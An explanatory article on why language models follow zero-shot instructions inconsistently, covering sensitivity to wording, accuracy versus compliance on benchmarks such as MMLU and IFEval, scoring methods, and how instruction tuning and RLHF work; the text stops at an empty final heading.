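# Inconsistent zero-shot instruction following in language models, and why users find them capricious

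## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and most people use one by typing a request in ordinary words. Zero-shot instruction following means carrying out such a request when it includes no worked example. Models do this inconsistently. A model that does well on professional exams can miss a simple requirement about length or format, then meet the same requirement a minute later because the user rephrased it.

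In an invented example, a user gives a model a hard medical licensing exam question about a patient with failing kidneys and a slow pulse, and the model picks the right option out of five. The user then asks for the reason in one sentence and adds, "Avoid using any number of words other than eight." The model replies, "Kidney failure raised the patient's blood potassium, which slowed the heart." The explanation is medically correct but has eleven words. When the user tries "Answer using exactly eight words" instead, the model replies, "Kidney failure raised blood potassium, slowing the heart," which has eight.

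Recorded cases can look more trivial than that. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the same two phrasings, with five in place of eight. When asked for exactly five words, the model answered "Jupiter is the largest planet." When told to avoid any other number of words, it answered "Jupiter is the largest planet here." The word "here" adds no information and makes the answer six words long.

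A user who runs into this a few times may call the model capricious, in the ordinary sense that its behaviour changes for no reason they can see. The training or the wording of the instruction may well explain the change.

### Three claims inside one complaint

The complaint contains three claims, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that a model's exam scores do not predict its compliance, meaning whether its responses meet the requirements in the request. A researcher can check this by measuring both in the same models and seeing whether those with higher exam scores also comply more often.

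Another claim is that compliance varies for no reason the user can see. To test this, a researcher keeps the task fixed, changes only the wording or repeats the same prompt, and has people confirm that the different wordings mean the same thing, as Zhan and colleagues did with five annotators. This claim can be false even when the claim about test scores is true. If a model with high exam marks ignored every word limit, its marks would be a poor guide to compliance, but it wouldn't be capricious because it would fail in the same way every time.

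The last claim is that the variation lowers trust, meaning the user's belief that the output will be good. Testing this claim requires studying users, not just models. In interviews for *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), one participant who had seen differing answers to a logic puzzle asked, "Do I know what will happen the next time I use the system?" and answered, "Absolutely not." Another said a single answer would have earned more trust, "because I don't know any better." Only five people worked on that puzzle, so these remarks don't measure the effect of variation on trust. The second remark also suggests that lower trust can be justified, because a user who trusts an unreliable model less after seeing it vary has learned something true.

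### From predicting text to taking instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The software generates every answer by repeatedly picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again.

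Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares the main stage of training to autocomplete. The model takes in a text one word at a time and predicts the next word, and training gradually adjusts it to give the actual next word a higher probability in similar contexts. A base model has had only this training. It is good at continuing text, and it treats an instruction as more text to continue. Given "Explain the diagnosis in eight words", it might produce a second exam question, because one exam question often follows another on a web page. People got around this by writing text whose natural continuation was the answer, such as Bowman's example, "The translation of 'cat' in French is".

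A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt also contains a few examples of the task with their answers. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints the usual illustration of a zero-shot prompt, the line "Translate English to French:" followed by the word "cheese" and an arrow. Adding several English words with their French translations between the instruction and "cheese" makes the prompt few-shot. The examples influence only the text that follows them and don't change the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

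These definitions come from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They considered zero-shot the most challenging setting and thought it "unfairly hard" in some cases. For example, even a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200m dash would have to guess which columns to include. Some apparent failures to follow instructions are therefore due to incomplete instructions. A request for exactly eight words leaves much less to guess, which is one reason researchers like such requests.

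Instruction tuning turned text predictors into systems that carry out requests. The developer trains a base model further on instructions paired with good responses. The tuned model still predicts tokens, but the training has changed which continuations are likely. This change is incomplete, and Bowman describes instruction following as "grafted onto" the model with "highly imperfect tools".

### Accuracy and compliance

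A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a few possible answers, only one of them correct. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. This measures accuracy, or whether the content of a response is correct.

A constraint is a single requirement on the response, such as a length, a format or a forbidden word. Compliance means meeting the constraints, and it is separate from accuracy. The eleven-word sentence about potassium is accurate but too long. "Liver failure raised blood potassium, slowing the heart" has the required eight words but names the wrong organ.

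A checker is a program that determines whether a response meets a constraint, which is possible for only some constraints. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to write fewer than 400 words, which a word counter can check without human judgement. A checker that reads only the finished text cannot determine whether a model obeyed an instruction to read each file individually. A checker can also be stricter than a person would be. The one Zhan and colleagues used counts everything between spaces as a word, including headings, so a perfect eight-word sentence under the heading "Answer:" is counted as nine words and fails.

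Real prompts often contain constraints, many of which a simple program could not check. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 distinct prompts from software published on GitHub and used a language model to label their parts. The prompts averaged 2.28 constraints each, counting restrictions, style and format requirements, and prohibitions. About 27 percent had none, nearly 14 percent had five or more, and the most in any prompt was 155. One example, "don't make the answers too long", gives no word limit, so counting words would not show whether a response complies.

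Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, found a neat way to pull accuracy and compliance apart. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and asked for the correct option, then gave it the same question and asked for an incorrect one. In the second condition a model that picks the correct option has ignored the instruction, although a scoring program that knows only the answer key would mark it as accurate. Their main measure looks only at questions the model gets right when asked normally:

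$$\text{failure rate} = P(\text{correct answer when told to deviate} \mid \text{correct answer when asked normally})$$

Without this restriction, a model that cannot do the task would often get credit for following the instruction when it had only given a wrong answer by accident.

The test covered five sizes of one model family, Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, with results averaged over three wordings of each instruction. On middle-school reading-comprehension questions, the smallest model had a failure rate of 95.7 percent, as it plainly had the answer and gave it regardless of the instruction. The largest model's rate was 4.2 percent. On two sets of science questions, the rate fell from 79.8 to 0.5 percent and from 70.6 to 1.4 percent between the smallest and largest models. Similar tests, which asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment or double the answer to a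 sum, showed the same general trend with one exception. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion model was the most accurate of the five, at 97 percent, but it gave the undoubled answer more often than the 9-billion model did.

This supports a weaker claim about test scores than the usual complaint makes. Accuracy does not guarantee compliance, and a benchmark score alone would not have revealed that the smallest model was ignoring its instructions. But in this family the two mostly improved together as the models grew, so a high score was some evidence of compliance. The test also made compliance easier on the multiple-choice questions. The software compared the model's scores for the letters A to D and took the highest, so a model could not fail by writing a paragraph where the user wanted a letter. Asking for a wrong answer is useful because it forces a conflict between being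 correct and following the instruction, but few people ever make that request in normal use.

### From few-shot prompts to plain requests

In 2020, language models worked best when they were shown examples. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. It scored 64.3 percent with an instruction alone (zero-shot), 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with several. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the gap was much wider on some other tasks, such as reading comprehension. They suspected that an instruction alone looks too unlike the text a base model has learned to continue. Their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3's zero-shot results on 20 of 25 datasets. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu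 and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on responses that people had written or ranked, and called the result InstructGPT. By 2023, instruction-tuned models were in wide public use, and Bowman described their characteristic fault, which is that they often fail at a task when asked, then do it correctly once the user slightly rewords the request.

Bowman concluded from this that a failure is not reliable evidence that the model lacks the skill, because another phrasing may bring the skill out. A single success is also weak evidence that the model has the skill, since it may have memorised that example or a shortcut to it. These cautions apply to nearly every experiment on the subject. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) had the same problem in their tests for *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, where it was hard to tell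 whether the prompt or the model was to blame for a poor result. Bowman also noted that once a user has found a phrasing that works, the model will often do well with it across many instances of the task. A model may therefore look capricious to someone who writes a new prompt for each request and fairly steady to someone who reuses a tested one.

Bowman was writing about the models of early 2023. The problem persists in newer models, at least for word counts. In June 2026, Zhan and colleagues queried models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and wording alone still changed how often the responses complied.

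The way people prompt language models has changed. When Ouyang and colleagues set out to train the first InstructGPT models, they had to pay contractors to write instructions, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 that kind of prompt. Plain requests are now normal. *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?* (Della Porta, Lambiase and Palomba, 2025) classified the prompts in ChatGPT conversations that software developers had shared publicly. Plain zero-shot requests were the most common kind, ahead of few-shot prompts and zero-shot requests that also encouraged step-by-step reasoning. Examples are also rare in prompts that a developer writes once and a program runs repeatedly, although the effort of adding them would be most worthwhile there. Among the prompting techniques that Basmov and colleagues identified in their GitHub collection, samples of the desired output made up 3.3 percent of instances,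 while telling the model what role to play made up more than 45 percent. Both studies covered only developers, who know more about prompting than most people do, so it would be surprising if casual users supplied worked examples more often.

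## What a multiple-choice score measures and leaves out

Before evaluation software can score a multiple-choice question, it has to determine which answer the model gave. There are two main ways to do this, and they can produce different results for the same model on the same question. Most of the experiments below use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25 percent.

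### Probability scoring and written answers

Under probability scoring, the model never writes a reply. The software gives it the question, the four options and usually a cue such as "Answer:", then runs it once to get a probability for every token that could come next. It looks up the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest as the model's choice:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_{o \in \{A, B, C, D\}} p(o)$$

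Here $p(o)$ is the probability that the next token is the letter $o$. The comparison excludes all other tokens, however likely they are.

To score written answers, the software has the model generate a reply as usual, works out which option the reply chooses, and compares that option with the answer key. An exact-match scorer accepts only the bare label, such as "B". A lenient scorer uses text patterns or another language model to find the choice in the reply.

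In an invented example, the question is which blood abnormality most likely slowed the pulse of a patient with kidney failure. The options are A, low sodium; B, high potassium; C, low glucose; and D, low chloride. The prompt ends with "Respond with only the letter." The model gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 0.70 |
| Based | 0.14 |
| B | 0.08 |
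| A | 0.04 |
| C | 0.02 |
| D | 0.01 |
| All others together | 0.01 |

Probability scoring compares the letters' probabilities, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, picks B and marks the question right. If the model writes its answer instead, the most likely first word is "The", and the model continues, "The most likely cause is high potassium." An exact-match scorer marks this wrong because the prompt asked for only a letter. A lenient scorer would accept it because the sentence clearly chooses B. But ranking B first among the letters doesn't guarantee that the model will choose B when it writes a sentence. It could have ended this one with "low sodium", which even a lenient scorer would mark wrong.

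The four letters in the example have a total probability of 0.15. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this total the option mass and treats a median below 0.5 as a warning sign. In one real case from the paper, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked Alibaba's Qwen3-4B how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. The model put nearly all its probability on "A", the answer to the quoted question, and about five trillionths on the five numbers combined. Software that compares only the five numbers still returns a forecast. When allowed to write freely, the model wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts from probability scoring were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right.

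Researchers scored the options by probability because base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Look at the Text*. That reason is weaker for instruction-tuned models, which can state their choice in words and often begin with a word like "Sure" instead of an option. The method also takes little compute and remains common. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) still calls it the standard protocol for MMLU.

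### How far the two methods disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU questions to six instruction-tuned models and asked for only a single letter. They used a trained classifier to extract the choice from each written reply, then compared it with the most probable letter. The two differed on 9.0 percent of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51.4 percent for Llama 2 7B. A mismatch doesn't always change the mark, since both choices can be wrong. Llama 2 7B scored 34.9 percent by probability and 41.0 percent by written answer, while Mixtral scored 65.9 and 66.3. The gap was wider for Google's Gemma 7B in *Look at the Text*, at 30.2 percent by probability and 50.8 by written answer. It usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so its first token revealed little about its choice.

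In these two studies, probability scoring mostly understated what the models knew, even though they didn't have to write an answer. The exception was the subject "moral scenarios", where Llama 2 7B refused every question. A user would have got no answers, but probability scoring still produced a preferred letter for each question. Written answers also changed less than the probabilities did when the researchers added typos or reordered the options, so probability scoring can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is in use.

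*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token of a model's reply can mislead. It may not be an answer label, or it may be one only by accident, as in "A possible answer could be C". To remedy this, the researchers started the reply for the model with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". This raised the MMLU score of Gemma 2 9B from 33.9 to 72.1 percent but barely changed that of Qwen2 7B, which went from 68.9 to 69.1. Asking for the format in the prompt was less dependable. It raised Gemma 2 9B to 70.2 percent but lowered Ministral 8B from 62.1 to 57.0. The higher scores are probably better estimates of knowledge, but they aren't evidence that the models follow format instructions, because the researchers had supplied the part of the reply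 that the models were getting wrong.

Newer models have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured Qwen3-14B's MMLU score as 77.2 percent from its written answers but 21.1 percent from the letter probabilities at the first position of its chat replies. A more traditional form of probability scoring, with five worked examples and no chat formatting, gave 75.8 percent. The low score therefore came from reading a position where the letter did not reliably appear, and probability scoring can work well with a suitable prompt. Verma also found a gap between written answers and chat-reply probabilities of 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.6 for Mistral 7B, so no standard correction would fix old scores.

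Scores for written answers also depend on how the test is run. Verma scored one set of Qwen3-8B's replies to school-level arithmetic problems under three rules for finding the final answer, and the scores ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. In another test, the same model's accuracy was 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply but 0.08 percent with a limit of eight, which cut off almost every reply before it reached an answer.

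### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Most of these methods are designed to recover the model's choice whatever the format of its reply. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2026) made the format part of the test by counting a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the label of the right option. A model therefore had to choose the right option and follow a very simple instruction about how to give it.

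The 20 instruction-tuned models tested had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and OLMo 2 families. The questions came from MMLU and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer options. The software always took the most probable token, so the replies involved no random sampling.

In the first experiment, each question appeared with its options labelled by letters, by numbers or by Roman numerals. The instruction changed to match, for example "Pick the correct option (A,B,C,D). Respond with only the letter". Nothing else changed. These are the average MMLU scores and those of six of the models, in percent:

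| Model | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 63.06 | 42.16 | 32.62 |
| Phi-3 mini | 64.37 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.68 | 13.12 | 21.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.38 | 29.10 | 2.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.60 | 47.48 | 8.40 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.57 | 79.91 | 78.72 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 72.28 | 71.12 | 71.55 |

Ten of the 20 models scored below 25 percent with Roman numerals, worse than picking a permitted label at random, and five did so with letters. A model's size did not reliably predict how well it would do. The two 32-billion-parameter models' scores hardly changed with the labels, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 72 points lower with Roman numerals than with numbers. Successive versions of Mistral 7B improved from 8.44 to 24.73 to 45.38 percent with Roman numerals without getting larger. On MMLU-Pro, the average score was 35.50 percent with numbers and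 22.33 percent with letters.

Many of the failed replies were numbers. On MMLU-Pro, when the prompt asked for a letter, only 5.98 percent of the smallest Qwen model's replies were permitted letters, but 91.89 percent were either a letter or a number. A person might guess that "2" means the second option, but a program that accepts only letters would reject it.

The test procedure can greatly change the score of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. Cappelletti and colleagues measured 63.1 percent on MMLU from first-token probabilities and 68.4 percent when they supplied the opening of the response. Lim and Lim measured 65.38 percent with numbers as option labels and 2.93 percent with Roman numerals. The two teams used different prompts, so the comparison between them is rough, but differences in knowledge could not plausibly explain such a wide range.

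The second experiment tested 17 of the models, leaving out the three largest, and removed the instruction but kept the question and the labelled options. Average MMLU accuracy fell by 1.87 points with numbers, 5.71 with letters and 10.84 with Roman numerals, although the fall for letters was not statistically significant. Qwen2.5 7B lost 41.64 points with Roman numerals, so the instruction had clearly been helping it. But two small Qwen models did better with letters without being told to use them, one of them by 14.59 points. The lower scores should not be read as disobedience, since a model that writes a full sentence when the prompt doesn't ask for a bare label has broken no instruction.

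In the third experiment, Lim and Lim gave the same 17 models only the option labels, with the text of the options deleted. A model that picks any permitted label should get about 25 percent on MMLU by luck. The average was 23.34 percent with numbers, 13.90 with letters and 12.97 with Roman numerals. On MMLU-Pro, where luck gives about 10 percent, the averages were 10.23, 4.94 and 5.21. This experiment is the weakest of the four as evidence of failure. Someone who asks for the correct option without supplying any has probably made a mistake, and pointing this out is arguably more helpful than guessing, yet it scores zero. But this doesn't explain why scores differed between label types, because the options were missing in all three versions.

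The fourth experiment put three worked examples, all in the required format, before each MMLU-Pro question and again tested all 20 models. Average accuracy rose by 3.14 points with letters and fell by 0.21 with numbers, and no label style showed a statistically significant change. Some individual models changed much more, in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B gained 26.56 points with letters and lost 13.62 with numbers. The share of replies that gave a permitted Roman numeral rose from 10.61 to 83.16 percent for Llama 3.1 70B but fell from 99.31 to 82.40 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. Lim and Lim conclude that examples are not a dependable remedy across models, though in their data examples helped some models a great deal.

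They also compared five of the models with their base versions, with and without examples. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five. At least part of the preference for numbers therefore seems to come from the earlier training on ordinary text.

### Separating the two kinds of error

Under exact-match scoring a correct reply is always a permitted label, so the score splits neatly into compliance and accuracy:

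$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{permitted label}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{permitted label})$$

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) divides errors in much the same way. It classifies a response that gives none of the candidate answers as a format or instruction-following problem, and a wrong choice among the candidates as a separate kind of failure.

Lim and Lim report both the score and the share of permitted labels on MMLU-Pro, so one can work out the remaining factor by division. For Llama 3.1 70B without examples, the results in percent are:

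| Labels | Exact-match score | Permitted label | Correct, given a permitted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 53.09 | 100.00 | 53.1 |
| Letters | 25.28 | 32.15 | 78.6 |
| Roman numerals | 8.06 | 10.61 | 76.0 |

The model scored low with letters and Roman numerals entirely because it often failed to answer with a permitted label. When it did give a letter, it was right almost four times out of five.

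The last column covers every question in the row for numbers, but only a third of them in the row for letters and a tenth in the row for Roman numerals. Those may have been easier questions, so the higher accuracy with letters doesn't show that letters made the model better at answering. The run with three examples fits this explanation. The share of permitted letters rose to 67.85 percent and the score to 41.03, so accuracy when the model gave a permitted letter was 60.5 percent. Adding harder questions to the group would explain the fall from 78.6. The row for numbers is therefore the best guide to what the model knew. By that measure, it knew about 53 answers in every 100 but got credit for 25 with letters.

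The choice of label can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5 14B scored 48.76 percent on MMLU-Pro when the answer options were numbered, a little below Llama 3.1 70B. With letters, it gave a permitted label 97 percent of the time and scored 52.52 percent, more than twice Llama's result. Someone comparing only the letter scores would think Qwen had far more knowledge.

These experiments tested only open models, the newest from spring 2025, which limits how far the results apply to current systems. Lim and Lim ran the 70-billion-parameter class on about 5 percent of the questions, so the Roman-numeral row above is based on roughly 60 permitted replies. They also compressed every model to 4-bit precision, which saves memory but can reduce quality. Compression probably doesn't explain the main result, because the same compressed models gave a permitted label 98.81 percent of the time when the labels were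 numbers. Verma found that one 4-bit version of Qwen3-14B lost just 0.7 points on MMLU, though he did not test whether it kept to a format.

Exact matching is the harshest choice in the design. A reply such as "B. High potassium" scores zero, even though it would satisfy nearly anyone. The scores therefore overstate the problem for a user who reads the reply. They are more realistic for a program that passes the label to the next step and can't parse anything else.

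### General scores and instruction following in newer models

Among models from 2023, knowledge and instruction following were only loosely related. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares scores on MMLU with scores on FollowBench, which tests how well models handle a growing number of constraints. GPT-4 scored highest on both, with 86.4 percent on MMLU and 3.3 points on FollowBench, and GPT-3.5 came second on both. Below them, the two rankings differed. Llama 2 70B scored about nine points higher than the 13-billion version on MMLU but slightly lower on FollowBench.

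Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, made the comparison with stronger models. Their first test adds between one and ten compatible constraints to a writing task, such as a number of bullet points or a forbidden word. Their second adds up to six style rules to a short Python programming problem. A program checks every constraint, and a reply passes only if it meets them all. For three models, they set the results beside MMLU and IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with at most three checkable constraints per prompt. All figures are percentages:

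| Model | MMLU | IFEval | All ten writing constraints | All six style rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5 | 86.1 | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 84.3 | 21 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.3 | 84.1 | 2 | 11 |

The three models score within about three points of each other on MMLU and two on IFEval. Under six style rules, their scores differ by up to 67 points, and the model with the best MMLU score comes last. Because the comparison covers only models with similar MMLU scores, it can't show whether MMLU separates weak models from strong ones. It does show that a small lead on MMLU barely helps predict which model will follow a detailed request.

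In the full results, all ten models got worse as constraints were added. GPT-4o met a single writing constraint 94 percent of the time and all ten constraints 21 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate thinking before it answers, did much better, falling from 100 to 78 percent at its highest effort setting. In the programming test, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable as style rules were added, but the share that worked and also followed every rule dropped sharply. A benchmark that only ran the code would have missed that drop.

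Harada and colleagues also found that the choice of judge can hide the problem. When they asked GPT-4o to assess replies to prompts with ten constraints, it passed 65.7 percent, while the checking programs passed 21.3 percent.

By late 2025, IFEval had become too easy to separate the best models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a score of 95.9 percent for GPT-5. A high score is some evidence that a model can follow simple constraints, but weaker evidence that it will follow instructions in a particular kind of work. *IFMTBench* (2026) ranked 15 models on IFEval and on its own test of translation instructions. The rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order, mostly because the smallest models were at the bottom of both lists and the largest at the top. Among the best eight models it fell to 0.65, and with so few models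 even that could be chance. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model came first on IFEval, with 93.16 percent, and fourth on translation instructions.

A buyer can infer from general scores that a large recent model will probably follow instructions better than a tiny one, as with the Qwen3.5 models that Farajidizaji and Raina tested. The scores are much less useful for choosing between two good models, which is the decision most buyers face.

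Comparing versions of the same model rules out size as the cause of a difference in scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) tested methods for selecting the examples used in instruction tuning. The selected data improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Instruction tuning can therefore raise a model's general scores without making it much better at following instructions.

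## How models are trained to follow instructions, and where the training falls short

### Why a base model may answer a request with more requests

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, compared the new model with GPT-3. One prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the published sample, GPT-3 produced four more requests, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and followed by others about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT explained that people went to the moon and took pictures.

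GPT-3's reply makes sense as a continuation of the text. A base model gives a whole continuation a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the continuation. An explanation of the moon landing is a plausible continuation, but so is another request, because the line could come from a worksheet or a list of essay topics and the prompt doesn't indicate its source. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, described the behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) as guessing a pattern "if this was text on a random webpage". Once the model has generated "Explain" as the first token of the reply, a second request becomes very likely, and each new request makes the text look more like a list.

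A few worked examples in the prompt can remove this ambiguity, but the user has to supply them every time. Instruction tuning makes the model more likely to continue a prompt with an answer even without examples.

### Supervised instruction tuning

The first large instruction-tuning projects reused datasets built for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. To train FLAN, Wei and colleagues took 62 public datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. A film review labelled "positive" might become a question about whether the review is positive or negative, with "positive" as the answer. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a review.

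Training then raised the probability of each correct answer given its instruction. The result was a 137-billion-parameter model that answered instructions directly.

A model tuned on 62 datasets might learn only those datasets and not how to follow instructions in general. To check, Wei and colleagues sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and tested FLAN only on types left out of its tuning. Before testing whether FLAN could tell if one sentence implies another, for instance, they removed every dataset of that type and retrained the model. They also tuned versions on the same inputs and answers with no instructions, or with only the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse on new types of task, so practice on many tasks could not explain the whole improvement.

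FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amounted to completing a sentence or paragraph. Instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a different result with smaller models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their T0 model had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from held-out tasks. Even a 3-billion-parameter version improved with tuning. They credited both a different kind of base model and the variety of their prompts, which 36 contributors had written in whatever style they liked.

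They tested the effect of that variety by changing the number of wordings per dataset. Going from one wording to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between test wordings on 7. Adding datasets did less to reduce prompt sensitivity. Going from 39 to 49 training datasets raised median scores on all five datasets compared, but narrowed the spread on only one. A model can thus get better at new tasks while remaining just as sensitive to how a user words them.

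### Learning from human preferences

Public datasets mostly contain tasks with a short correct answer, but Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Open-ended requests, such as one for a story about a bear at the beach, have no single correct answer, so InstructGPT's training used human judgements of quality, in three steps.

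The first step resembled FLAN's training. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with these responses.

For the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. For every pair in which a contractor preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, training reduced the loss

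$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $x$ is the prompt. If the preferred response gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5, the loss is about 0.31. If the rewards are the other way round, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes them apart in the right direction.

The third step was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The tuned model wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. In its basic form, the quantity to maximise was the average of

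$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the probability of the response under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is its probability under the model from the first step. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the earlier one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model might learn to produce odd responses that the reward model overrates. During this step, the final InstructGPT models also trained on some text of the kind originally used to train GPT-3, which reduced the drop in performance on standard benchmarks.

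The results explain why the method spread. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN data 78 percent of the time, and to one tuned on the T0 data 79 percent. The test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts, which gave it an advantage, but results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

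OpenAI described instruction training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of the original training. This fits the complaint that a model can have a skill and still not use it when asked. How reliably a model uses a skill on request depends on this second stage of training.

The method also rewards compliance only indirectly. The contractors recorded whether each response met the constraints in its prompt, and InstructGPT met them more often than GPT-3. But the reward model learned from overall rankings, so its single score combined accuracy, tone, usefulness and compliance. If a prompt asked for exactly eight words, a clear explanation of eleven could outrank a clumsy one that complied. Contractors also agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the rankings were noisy. Later methods train models against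 automatic constraint checkers, which give a more direct signal.

### Unfamiliar wordings

If tuning teaches a model to understand instructions, a new wording of a familiar task should work about as well as one from its training data. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) reports a test of this on three families of open models whose tuning data was public. The researchers had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions for tasks in MMLU and another benchmark, BIG-bench Lite, and compared these with instructions from the models' own tuning data.

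Averaged over all tasks, the new instructions lowered accuracy by between 2.2 and 5.6 points, depending on the model. The averages conceal some much larger losses. These are five of the results, in percent:

| Model | Type of task | Wordings seen in training | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Choosing among several categories | 32.1 | 16.4 |
| Alpaca 13B | Choosing among several categories | 36.7 | 22.7 |
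| T0++ 11B | Yes-or-no classification | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| Flan-T5 11B | Yes-or-no classification | 65.6 | 63.6 |
| Flan-T5 11B | MMLU questions | 53.2 | 52.7 |

MMLU scores barely changed, probably because there are few ways to ask someone to pick one of four options. When Sun and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the prompts, the students' MMLU instructions were close to those in the training data, while their BIG-bench Lite instructions were further away. Larger Flan-T5 models, up to 11 billion parameters, did not have a smaller gap between seen and new wordings.

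In a second experiment, the researchers gave the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 deliberately wrong instructions, taken from its training data but belonging to a completely different task. On average over seven datasets, the model did better with these than with correct instructions it had not seen.

The meaning of the instructions may still have affected the model's answers. The wrong instructions specified the same answer format as the right ones, and the model could often infer the task from the question and possible answers in the prompt. A familiar instruction may have worked mainly as a signal to produce an answer in a familiar format. That would still disappoint users, who can't know which phrasings a developer used in training.

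Only the developer can repeat this test on a model whose tuning data is secret, so there is no direct measure of how much of the gap remains in the best current models. Those models were trained on far more instructions than the models in the test, which should leave fewer wordings unfamiliar. But equivalent phrasings still gave different results in Zhan and colleagues' word-count tests, so the extra training has not eliminated prompt sensitivity.

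### Instructions that go against habit

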